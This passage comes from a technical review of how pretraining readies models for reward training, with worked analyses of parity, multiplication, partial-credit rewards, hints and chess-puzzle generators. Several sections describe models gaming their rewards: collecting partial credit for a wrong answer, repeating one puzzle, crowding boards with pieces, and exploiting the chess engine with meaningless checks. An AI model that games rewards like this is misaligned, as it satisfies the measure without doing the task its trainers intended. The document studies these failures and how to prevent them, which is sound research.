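In the chess study, Feng and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest test loss. They note that training the transformer for longer produced more puzzles but less novelty, and that choosing by test loss may have stopped training before the puzzle rate peaked. A higher puzzle rate does not necessarily mean better coverage, though, because a network that memorises its training examples would also produce more puzzles.

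#### Limits of the theory

The theory assumes the data contain good responses with a reasonable probability. If they don't, copying the data more faithfully will not help. The main theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. It applies to the model that fits the training set best, which ordinary training may not find. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can have much worse coverage on long outputs, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

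The paper lists several other simplifications. Its analysis splits each training text into a prompt and a response, and uses the same distribution of prompts before and during reward training. It also compares whole responses, although for a mathematics problem it may be enough to cover the right answer, however it is reached. The same objection applies to chess, where a generator can write legal positions without giving much probability to any particular position in the data. Coverage is necessary for best-of-N sampling, but the minimum that reinforcement learning needs is still unknown.

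Coverage is also hard to measure, because the true probability of a response in the data is usually unknown. Coverage considers only the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't capture what internal features might add. Chen and colleagues leave a measure that includes those features to future work.

### A small case worked out: parity

A task with a known solution clearly shows how imitation prepares a model for reward. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights to calculate parity, which is the product of a list of bits, each +1 or −1. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, the answer is +1.

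Parity is hard to learn from answers alone because changing any single bit reverses the result, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. It becomes easy when the examples include the running product after each bit (here +1, −1, +1, +1), because each step then depends only on the previous product and one new bit.

The training data mixed short examples, which gave only the answer, with long ones that showed these intermediate steps. The main experiment used 50 bits, and a quarter of the examples were long. After 50,000 steps of next-token training on 256 fresh examples each, or 12.8 million in all, the model still did no better than chance under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

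The model had nevertheless learned the method. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote long answers about a quarter of the time and got them right. The rest were short guesses, right half the time. With $p$ as the share of long examples, the overall accuracy is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5% for $p = 0.25$, which matches the experiments.

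Greedy decoding hides this ability because it takes the more likely option at the second token, where the model either continues with the working or stops. A long answer always begins with the first bit, and a short guess equals the first bit half the time. Given that the first token matches, the probability of continuing is $2p/(1+p)$ and the probability of stopping is $(1-p)/(1+p)$. For $p = 0.25$ these are 40% and 60%, so greedy decoding stops. Continuing is more likely only when $p$ exceeds 1/3, and the transformers' accuracy changed at about the same value.

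#### What the reward changes

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reward training, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Greedy accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100%, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. This improvement took only a tiny fraction as many sequences as pretraining.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in STaR, one of the three algorithms they tried. In each round the model writes many answers, the program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains by imitation on the rest. All the long answers survive but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long answers changes from $p_n$ to

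$$p_{n+1} = \frac{p_n}{p_n + (1-p_n)/2} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer, $p_n/(1-p_n)$, in each round. Greedy decoding succeeds once the odds exceed 1/2, which takes slightly more than $\log_2\frac{1-p}{2p}$ rounds:

| Share of long examples | Accuracy when sampling, before reward | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 9 |
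| 0.0001% | 50.00005% | 19 |

Tsilivis and colleagues prove two theorems about this process for a simplified model made of linear predictors. The first is that after pretraining for a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits and in $1/p$, the model writes long correct answers with probability close to $p$, but greedy decoding fails if $p$ is below 1/3. The second is that STaR then needs only on the order of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ rounds before greedy decoding always gives the right answer. This second proof uses a reward that checks the working as well as the final answer.

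Although STaR needs few rounds, both pretraining and each round take more steps as the examples become rarer (smaller $p$), and errors left over from pretraining can double in each round. The total number of steps remains manageable if $p$ shrinks only polynomially as the number of bits grows, but efficient learning is no longer guaranteed if $p$ shrinks exponentially.

In this example, the model learned how to calculate parity from imitation, and reward training only made it use the working every time. The result therefore depends on the training data containing some correct worked examples.

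#### Starting reward training too early

Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it began before the model had learned the long answers well enough. In some runs, the answers grew longer but the model still didn't solve the task.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that each of the 50 steps in a long answer has an independent error rate of $e$. An error reverses the running product and a second one reverses it back, so the final answer is right with probability

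$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^{50}}{2}$$

If each step is right 95% of the time, the final answer is right 50.3% of the time, barely better than a guess. The reward then hardly favors long answers. If each step is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right 68% of the time. That is enough to make the answers longer, but length alone will not make them reliable.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Tsilivis and colleagues report results for rarer long examples too. Multiplying the pretraining steps by the batch size of 256 and the share of long examples gives the number of long examples that each model had seen:

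| Share of long examples | Pretraining steps | Long examples seen | Reward training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 256,000 | Unreliable with all three algorithms |
| 25% | 5,000 | 320,000 | Could fail despite longer answers |
| 10% | 20,000 | 512,000 | Succeeded in most settings |
| 5% | 50,000 | 640,000 | Succeeded more often |
| 25% | 20,000 | 1,280,000 | Rose quickly to 100% |

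The outcome seems to correlate more closely with the number of long examples than with their share of the data or the length of training. This pattern is rough and comes from only a few runs per setting, but it fits the idea that the model must first master the individual steps.

#### Harder tasks

A blind guess earns a reward half the time in parity, but rarely in multiplication, as in chess. A guessed product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in $10^{10}$ attempts. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks from random weights on 808,000 multiplication problems, a quarter of which showed the working. Accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero during supervised pretraining and rose to 100% after the switch to reinforcement learning.

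Dropout could undo this preparation. It randomly disables parts of a network during training, and the standard reward-training program left it on while the model wrote its answers. As a result, the model produced no correct answers even in the first round. The researchers had to switch dropout off for reward training to work.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried the recipe on a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights, using grade-school word problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. The reward gave 5 points for each of two required tags, 20 for a correct answer anywhere in the response and 100 for a correct answer in the right place. After one pass of fine-tuning on the examples, the model already followed the format but mostly gave short answers. With reward training, its accuracy soon matched and then exceeded that of a model fine-tuned on fully worked examples. By the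 end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that these later gains drew on the model's original pretraining.

The hardest multiplication setting used seven-digit numbers and showed the working in only 10% of the examples. None of the three networks learned to write out the working during supervised pretraining, even after 38 hours on a GPU. Reward training then failed too, because a random guess would be right only about once in $10^{14}$ attempts.

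## How much pretraining is enough, and does partial credit lower the requirement?

Reward training on parity and multiplication could fail if it began before the model had learned enough from examples. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a language model becomes ready for reward training. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text and started reward training from checkpoints saved along the way.

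### Reward training on unfinished models

About 20% of the pretraining text was mathematics, and most of the rest was high-quality web text. From each checkpoint, the researchers tried reward training alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reward training. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Reward training gave credit for a correct final answer, with a partial score of 0.1 for following the format.

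The earliest checkpoint had processed about 4 billion tokens. Reward training raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reward training alone, which used no worked solutions, beat SFT alone and roughly matched SFT followed by reward training.

Writing 32 answers to each question made the model's 2% starting accuracy less of a handicap. If every answer had the same 2% chance of being correct, 48% of the groups of 32 would contain at least one correct answer. The true starting accuracy may have been lower, because the researchers measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt but tested the trained models without any. They included the examples because the unfinished models could not reliably follow instructions.

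On MATH, reward training improved every checkpoint by about 5% to 10% but never matched either method that used SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies in the June 2026 version of their study. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, was better at MATH from the start but gained no more from reward training than the small one did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining worked much better, and reward training alone then matched SFT. However, the added text included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so pretraining had already given the model some of the help that SFT would have provided.

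Pretraining on the right material seems to matter more than the total amount. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which reward training failed in contexts that were almost absent from pretraining, but generalised well when those contexts made up more than 1% of the pretraining data.

#### More attempts per problem

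Bansal and colleagues also measured pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K, reward training straight from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Researchers disagree about whether a rise in pass@32 means a model has gained new abilities.

SFT had already raised pass@32 a lot, so the routes with and without it ended at about the same level. When SFT used all of the roughly 23 available solutions per question instead of one, SFT alone had the higher pass@32.

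#### The best of four seeds

For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the result depended heavily on the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in a training run. Some seeds led to large gains on GSM8K and others to almost none. The February 2026 version, *RL Excursions during Pretraining*, states that the team ran four seeds for these early checkpoints and reported the best one.

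The rise from 2% to 18% is therefore a best case. If each seed has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the best of four seeds will succeed 68% of the time.

Training reward did not distinguish good seeds from bad ones. In one comparison at 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad run had nearly identical rewards on the training questions. On new questions, the bad run's reward reached only 10%, all of it from the format score, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. The model may have memorised answers or learned superficial patterns. This sensitivity to the seed disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

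The study shows that 4 billion tokens can be enough for grade-school problems, but it doesn't establish the minimum or test a network with random weights. Even the earliest checkpoint had already processed about 800 million tokens of mathematics, assuming the mathematics was spread evenly through the text.

More SFT doesn't always make reward training less likely to collapse. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reward training on a tool-using model with 30 billion weights. Training collapsed when it began after 1 or 16 rounds of SFT, but not after 8. After one round, the model already called its tools often but had not learned to use them effectively.

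### Raising and lowering the starting chance

Checkpoints differ in many ways besides their chance of success. Clay and colleagues changed that chance more directly. They used reward to train models to produce one exact sentence, a film quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. Before reward training, they fine-tuned some copies of each model on the sentence to make them more likely to write it, and trained other copies to avoid it.

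The sparse reward was zero unless the output contained the complete sentence. The team also tried a reward with partial credit, based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. With $D$ as this distance and $n$ as the length of the longer text, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{n}$$

A model that stops after "chocolates" has written 32 of the sentence's 68 characters and earns 0.47.

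They ran a second experiment on one problem from a mathematics competition, with partial credit for intermediate steps. These are the results for the unmodified models, in percent:

| Model and task | Success before | After sparse reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, sentence | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, sentence | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, sentence | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
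| Qwen3-8B, sentence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics problem | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. The next model in the table started with a success rate of about 0.5%. Clay and colleagues say that it failed entirely, but by their own count its success rate rose twentyfold, so the run may simply have ended too soon.

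These models also differ in size and training, but the modified copies support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning raised the starting chance of Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.96%. Training with the sparse reward then raised it to 92.5%, compared with 0.71% without fine-tuning. Every copy that had learned to avoid the sentence started at zero and stayed there.

The mathematics problem started with a slightly higher chance of success than the sentence did for Qwen2-7B, yet the sparse reward raised it only to 10.2%. This may be because every successful sentence contains the same tokens, so each success reinforces the same choices, while correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ considerably. These results therefore don't establish that the threshold lies between 0.5% and 3.5%.

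### Why there is no fixed threshold

Rare successes are a problem only if the learner makes too few attempts to find one. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a run needs. They trained small language models from random weights to imitate 9 million text puzzles, then switched to reward training.

In each puzzle, an agent has to remove an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools. The usual tool works 80% of the time. In 5% of cases, the lock has changed and only the other tool works. After two failures with the usual tool, the other tool is more likely to work. By changing the example games, the researchers varied how often the models switched at that point, from about 1 decision in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

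Most of the reward-trained models learned to switch for all nine test obstacles or for none of them. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine, 138 learned none and 19 fell in between. The best predictor was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. For $M$ groups of $N$ attempts, this number is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the pretrained model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem $i$. Half of the runs learned to switch when $S$ was about 35. One in ten did so when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

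When successes are rare, $S$ is close to the total number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success. If 35 successful groups are needed, the lowest workable starting chance is therefore about

$$q_{\min} \approx \frac{35}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

That is 0.35% for 10,000 attempts and 0.035% for 100,000. For the 28 million positions in the main chess run, it would be about one in 800,000, which is still far above the chance that a uniformly random board is legal.

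Experiments with larger budgets confirmed this. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it with the standard budget of 102,400 attempts. With four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

How the attempts were divided also mattered. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the budget covered only 400 problems. The lock had changed in about 20 of these, so $S$ could not exceed that number. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the result to 10 of 10.

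In a related comparison on word problems, Bansal and colleagues found that groups of 5 and 64 answers led to similar final accuracy, but the smaller groups needed much less compute, especially on questions that were hard for the model. If successes are rare, it may be better to use the available compute for more groups than for larger ones.

The figure of 35 isn't constant either. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a lower learning rate could double or triple it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Their formula also failed to predict the results for new model sizes. All their models had learned to play the game beforehand, so a single success could strengthen a skill they partly had. A network with random weights might need many more successes. But the count does explain why seeds matter so much near the threshold, where runs with identical settings can either succeed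 completely or fail completely.

### Giving credit for part of an answer

Partial credit can reduce the pretraining needed because the learner no longer has to get a whole output right by chance to earn any reward. In the sentence experiment, a reward based on edit distance raised the final success rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 10.0% to 48.8%. In theory, checking every token removes the exponential dependence on output length, but the checker must always judge unfinished outputs correctly.

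Clay and colleagues built something close to such a checker for a single competition problem. It asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include the pair $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117.

A second language model read each solution and gave credit for five steps, from starting a suitable factorisation to subtracting the pair counted twice. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the right answer was worth 1. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with this reward, whereas it reached 10.2% with the sparse reward.

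The effect is large, but the researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem and gave full reward for the answer 117, whatever reasoning came before it. The result shows that partial credit can help a model find a rare answer, but not that the model became better at algebra.

#### Separate rewards for format and content

Partial credit is easier to provide for validity, because a program can often check the rules. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, to write recipes in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. They combined several rewards:

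| What earns credit | Maximum contribution |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 1.0 |
| All required fields, such as ingredients and steps | 1.0 |
| Overlap with the reference recipe | 0.5 |
| Standard formatting around the JSON | 0.4 |

There was also a small penalty for outputs of the wrong length.

The model learned to write valid JSON during the first 100 training steps. The match with the reference recipe improved more slowly, mostly between steps 100 and 250. The weights favoured this order, and writing valid JSON was probably also the easier task for a pretrained model.

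By the end, 92.1% of the outputs were valid JSON, compared with 68.3% when Hu and Wu removed the reward for validity. When they removed the reward for required fields instead, 90.5% were still valid, but the share with the correct overall structure fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. Each reward therefore mainly improved the property it measured.

However, 68.3% is a high rate for a model that received no direct reward for validity. Much of its ability to write JSON probably came from pretraining, although the reward for matching the recipe may also have helped. The experiment shows that separate rewards can improve a model's use of a format it partly knows, but not that they could teach JSON to a network with random weights.

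### Getting stuck on partial credit

In all of these schemes, a perfect output earns the highest reward. Partial credit can still train a model to produce imperfect outputs, because they may be much easier to generate and earn almost as much.

Under edit distance, writing "you're" instead of the target's "youre" is an error of only one character. The wrong output still scores 0.99, so correcting it adds little reward. This probably explains why one of the models already trained on the sentence matched it less often after training with edit distance than with the sparse reward.

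The same thing happened on the mathematics problem. A copy of the model that had been trained away from the answer started at 0% accuracy. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Credit for the five steps totals exactly 0.6, and the wrong answer 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract the duplicate pair, also earns 0.6. The model appears to have received nearly all the available partial credit.

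Clay and colleagues expected some problems of this kind, so they made later steps earn more than earlier ones. Suppose every step earned 0.15. A model that completed three steps and stopped would have 0.45. If it continued, it would risk a penalty of 0.5 for running out of space before giving a final answer. If we assume such a failure leaves it with nothing, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 45%. With the actual values, three steps earn 0.20, so the chance only has to be above 20%.

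A model can also earn credit again by repeating easy steps. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for solutions that looped without reaching the answer.

Rewards for format have similar weaknesses. An empty pair of curly brackets is valid JSON, so it would receive Hu and Wu's full validity reward. A recipe with all the right fields but nonsensical contents would receive 2.0, and a perfect match with the reference would add only 0.5. Their model did not exploit this, and its content score was somewhat higher than after SFT (84.5% compared with 80.0%). But it could already write sensible recipes, so it was less likely to produce nonsense than a network that had learned nothing about food.

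#### Partial credit first, then all or nothing

One remedy is to remove the partial credit once it is no longer needed. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured patterns. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have learned it during pretraining.

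Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in the chosen family, even with 128 attempts at each, so it learned nothing from a reward for complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Programs can typically earn partial credit without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot would pass every test in which rejection is correct.

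They then took a checkpoint from this run and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles the model had not practised.

After the first stage, the model could produce complete solutions, but only extremely rarely. Each step included 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would provide about one success every 13 steps. Partial credit can therefore be useful without teaching the whole task, as long as it raises the success rate enough for the model to then learn from the sparse reward.

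This also shows that a model can learn a task at which it initially scores zero. Clay and colleagues' models did not learn such a task, perhaps because getting closer to a sentence in edit distance doesn't always make a model more likely to produce the whole sentence. Qwen3-8B, for instance, never produced the target in 10,000 samples, and its reward stayed flat even with partial credit.

### When there are no successes to build on

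Some methods estimate partial credit by letting the learner itself complete an unfinished answer many times and counting how often it succeeds. A step that raises this success rate earns credit.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that giving partial credit for individual steps doesn't help a model that never succeeds. They asked a model with 1.5 billion weights to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each. Every completion failed, so every step had an estimated value of zero. When they used stronger models to complete the answers, about half or more of the steps received some credit, but the model being trained began to output repeated characters.

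Mixing in easier examples worked much better, but only when they required the same method as the harder task. When half of the training examples had five branches of five points, the model learned both versions. Examples with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two paths and then give up. Examples with branches of only two points did not help either, because the model learned to look up the answer directly instead of searching.

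#### Supplying the opening of a solution

Another option is to keep the hard problem but give the model the start of a solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a known solution that allowed the model to succeed at least once. They then trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without these hints. They still rewarded only the final answer and never trained the model to imitate the hints.

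The table gives results on the hard problems without hints, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 |
| Reward, hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 |
| Reward, hard problems with and without hints | 15.50 | 42.53 |
| SFT on the full solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 |
| Reward, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.24 | 25.12 |
| The same mix, with hints | 13.98 | 36.42 |

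Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. Qu and colleagues found that without hints, training concentrated on problems the model could already solve and neglected the hard ones. This is consistent with the path-finding result, because the easy examples that helped there were smaller versions of the same task. In a small test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning considerably.

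Ordinary reward training also improved a lot on these supposedly unsolvable problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so some of these problems were probably just difficult. As in the chess ablation, an entropy bonus did not help. It made the outputs increasingly random without solving more problems.

The gains carried over to other tests. On problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, pass@1 was 37.8% after training with hints and 31.0% after ordinary reward training on the same hard problems.

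Qu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to solve a problem without the hint because it often goes back over the hint's steps while writing its answer, and so learns to continue from points it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

This method requires a model that can read a partial solution and build on it, which a network with random weights cannot do. For the chess generator, the closest equivalent would be a curriculum that begins with nearly finished boards. The curriculum would still need a supply of legal boards, but the generator would not have to learn by imitating them.

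## Does reward training keep the validity it inherits?

After imitation, 99.07% of the chess generator's positions were legal. In the first reward-training runs, the generator ended up writing mostly illegal positions, even though each one still scored −2. Feng and colleagues needed several safeguards to prevent this. Two of them drew on the imitation stage: a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained generator, and real puzzles mixed into the training batches.

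### From one good puzzle to illegal positions

The first runs used only the reward for finished positions and an entropy bonus. With bonus strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the average reward rose sharply towards 1 after several hundred steps, which meant that nearly every position counted as a puzzle. But the entropy fell towards zero at the same time, because the generator was writing the same puzzle over and over. This is called entropy collapse. Later in training, most of the positions it wrote became illegal.

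The reward didn't discourage repetition, because it rated each position separately. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with a valid-or-invalid reward, a policy that repeats one valid output scores the same as one that produces millions of different ones. Repetition is also easier to learn, because the network only has to memorise one token for each place in the string, while variety requires it to make many choices that fit together.

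Feng and colleagues don't explain why legal positions became rare afterwards. One plausible reason is that copies of one puzzle all earn the same reward, which leaves only the entropy bonus to change the weights. The bonus makes other tokens more likely whether or not they are legal. Once nearly all positions are illegal, the generator is stuck much like one with random weights.

A stronger bonus of 0.04 prevented the collapse, but the average reward never rose above zero. The generator crowded the board with pieces, often in dense clusters. Most squares in an ordinary puzzle are empty and therefore easy to predict, so filling them with assorted pieces is a simple way to raise entropy.

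### Rewarding only new puzzles

Feng and colleagues then added filters so that a puzzle scored a point only if it was also new. A puzzle that failed a filter scored 0, the same as a legal but uninteresting position.

The first filter required a minimum average entropy per token while the generator wrote the position. Unlike the bonus, it gave no extra reward for entropy above the threshold. On its own, it slowed the collapse but did not make training stable.

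The second filter required each puzzle to be a board distance of at least 6 from earlier ones, or roughly six changed pieces. Together, the two filters produced the first stable run. But the generator still passed them while repeating the same winning idea, by changing pieces that played no part in the solution.

A third filter therefore compared only the solutions' first moves. With all three filters and an entropy threshold of 0.6, training remained stable for 5,000 steps. An entropy of 0.6 is about the uncertainty in a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 71% and 29%.

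The filters also meant that the generator had to keep changing to earn rewards, so there was no single best policy for it to settle on. Each new puzzle went into a store of earlier ones, called the replay buffer, and similar puzzles earned no reward from then on. When Feng and colleagues applied the same filters to a generator with frozen weights, the rate at which it found new puzzles fell until it approached zero. In training runs of more than 5,000 steps, reward and entropy began to oscillate in opposite directions.

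### How a KL penalty changes the reward of a token

The filters can't tell a natural position from a strange one. For that, Feng and colleagues used the pretrained generator as a reference and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at each token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of this charge:

$$\text{charge}_t = \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

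Here $y_t$ is the chosen token and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The score for the finished output is added at the end.

Suppose White already has a queen, and the generator has reached another square. These probabilities are invented, with $\beta = 0.03$:

| Token chosen | Pretrained generator | Current generator | Log ratio | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 90% | 70% | −0.25 | −0.008 |
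| Second white queen | 0.1% | 20% | 5.30 | 0.159 |

If the generator places the queen and the position is a puzzle, the total reward falls from 1 to 0.84, ignoring the penalties for other tokens. If it leaves the square empty, it receives a small bonus, because it now assigns that token a lower probability than the pretrained generator does. Three pieces penalized as much as the queen would remove almost half of the reward for a puzzle.

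The same arithmetic shows how the penalty discourages repetition. A generator that writes one puzzle every time gives each of its tokens a probability of almost 100%. If the pretrained generator gave those tokens 55% on average (a geometric mean), the charges for all 77 tokens add up to

$$77 \times 0.03 \times \log\frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.38$$

This is more than the puzzle earns. With $\beta = 0.01$, the total is only 0.46, and repetition still pays.

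In the experiments, a KL penalty somewhat reduced entropy collapse, even without the entropy filter, and limited the crowding of boards. With an entropy bonus of 0.03 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the average entropy rose above 1.0, the level that Feng and colleagues associated with unnatural positions. A KL coefficient of 0.03 prevented this rise.

#### Why the penalty is not enough to keep variety

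For a reward of 0 or 1, the effect of a KL penalty at the theoretical optimum has a simple form. If the pretrained model succeeds with probability $q$, the best policy succeeds with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives this result and notes that the best policy still can't produce any output that had zero probability under the pretrained model. Successful outputs keep the relative probabilities they had under that model, so in theory the penalty fully preserves their variety.

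The chess training ended far from this optimum. With $\beta = 0.03$, the odds of success would grow by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{14}$, so almost every position would be a puzzle, even from a starting rate of 0.22%. The actual rate reached 2.5%. The formula also assumes a fixed reward, but the diversity filters kept changing it.

A network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings are valid. The trained policy's only input was the previous symbol, so it had to choose the last symbol without access to the first. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three strings: 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. After the first symbol, the policy can produce any of these strings by copying the previous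 symbol.

The penalty for gradual narrowing is also small. Suppose the chess generator stops writing positions that made up half of its former probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions. The divergence is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives a penalty of 0.02 points per position at $\beta = 0.03$. If it keeps only a thousandth of the former probability, the penalty is 0.21 points. The penalty is large when the generator repeats one puzzle, but it allows a great loss of variety before that point.

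This happens because the divergence is averaged over the current policy's outputs, so outputs it has stopped producing hardly count. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions while training language models. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence, but the opposite one, which rises when a model stops producing outputs it used to produce, fell much more slowly. The paper proposes adding samples from outside the current policy as anchors.

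### Real puzzles and a limit on pieces

Feng and colleagues used a similar remedy. They filled the replay buffer with about 100,000 selected Lichess puzzles at the start of training. Each training step drew 16 positions from the buffer and added them to the generator's own. Since these positions counted as successes, the updates made human puzzles more likely again, much as imitation does. This further reduced the divergence from the pretrained generator. The buffer was not essential, since one of the two main variants worked without it.

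The generator also learned to exploit the reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight, which raised both its reward and its entropy. Such positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become any of these pieces, but they are rare in real games. Without a rule against them, over 30% of the generated puzzles had more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, and the share tended to grow during training. Feng and colleagues then gave zero reward to any such position, and the share fell to about 5%.

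It may not have fallen further because such a board scored 0, the same as any dull legal position, instead of −2. Training therefore put little pressure on the model to stop producing such boards.

The same problem has occurred in chemistry. *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025) describes a generator that moved away from its training data towards molecules that had good predicted properties but would be very unstable in practice. The researchers added a check that every atom forms the right number of bonds.

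Even with the safeguards, some chess positions exploited Stockfish, for example by letting the defender give meaningless checks, which make a position harder for the engine but no more interesting. The eight strong players also rated the realism of the reward-trained generator's highest-scoring puzzles at 2.28 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.53 for Lichess puzzles and 2.74 for book puzzles. These differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the generator lost some realism.

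### What the second chess generator gave up

Selkee and colleagues used much the same safeguards for their diffusion model, including the limit on pieces. Legality rose in both runs, from 98.96% to as much as 99.94% in run v2. They did not test the safeguards separately, so the improvement may come more from the score of −2 for illegal positions than from the KL penalty.

The two runs involved different tradeoffs. The table compares the checkpoints the researchers selected. The distances measure how much each position or solution differs from the most similar one from the same generator.

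| | After imitation | Run v1 | Run v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | – | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Entropy bonus | – | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Board distance | 11.70 | 15.15 | 12.12 |
| Solution distance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Counter-intuitive, share of unique positions | 0.93% | 2.23% | 0.36% |
| Matching the themes, share of unique positions | 84.05% | 73.80% | 87.21% |

In run v1, the boards became more varied while the solutions became more alike, as also happened in the chess run that had got past the board-distance filter. Selkee and colleagues consider variety in solutions the most important kind of variety for practical use, and they judged v1 less useful despite its harder puzzles.

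Run v1 also collapsed. Its board distances began to fall rapidly after 3,000 steps, and its solution distance dropped suddenly after 4,500. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 3,500. The KL coefficient in v1 was more than three times as large as in v2, but the stronger penalty did not prevent collapse.

In run v2, the program chose parts of the winning move at random, and the generator had to build a position in which that move was best. The required move kept changing, so repeating one puzzle no longer worked. This run showed no real sign of collapse in 25,000 steps. The puzzles were easier as a result, although the reward formula probably contributed too. Selkee and colleagues still describe preventing collapse as the hardest part of the problem, since puzzles with similar themes tended to share the same ideas even in v2.

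### Does validity depend on the KL penalty?

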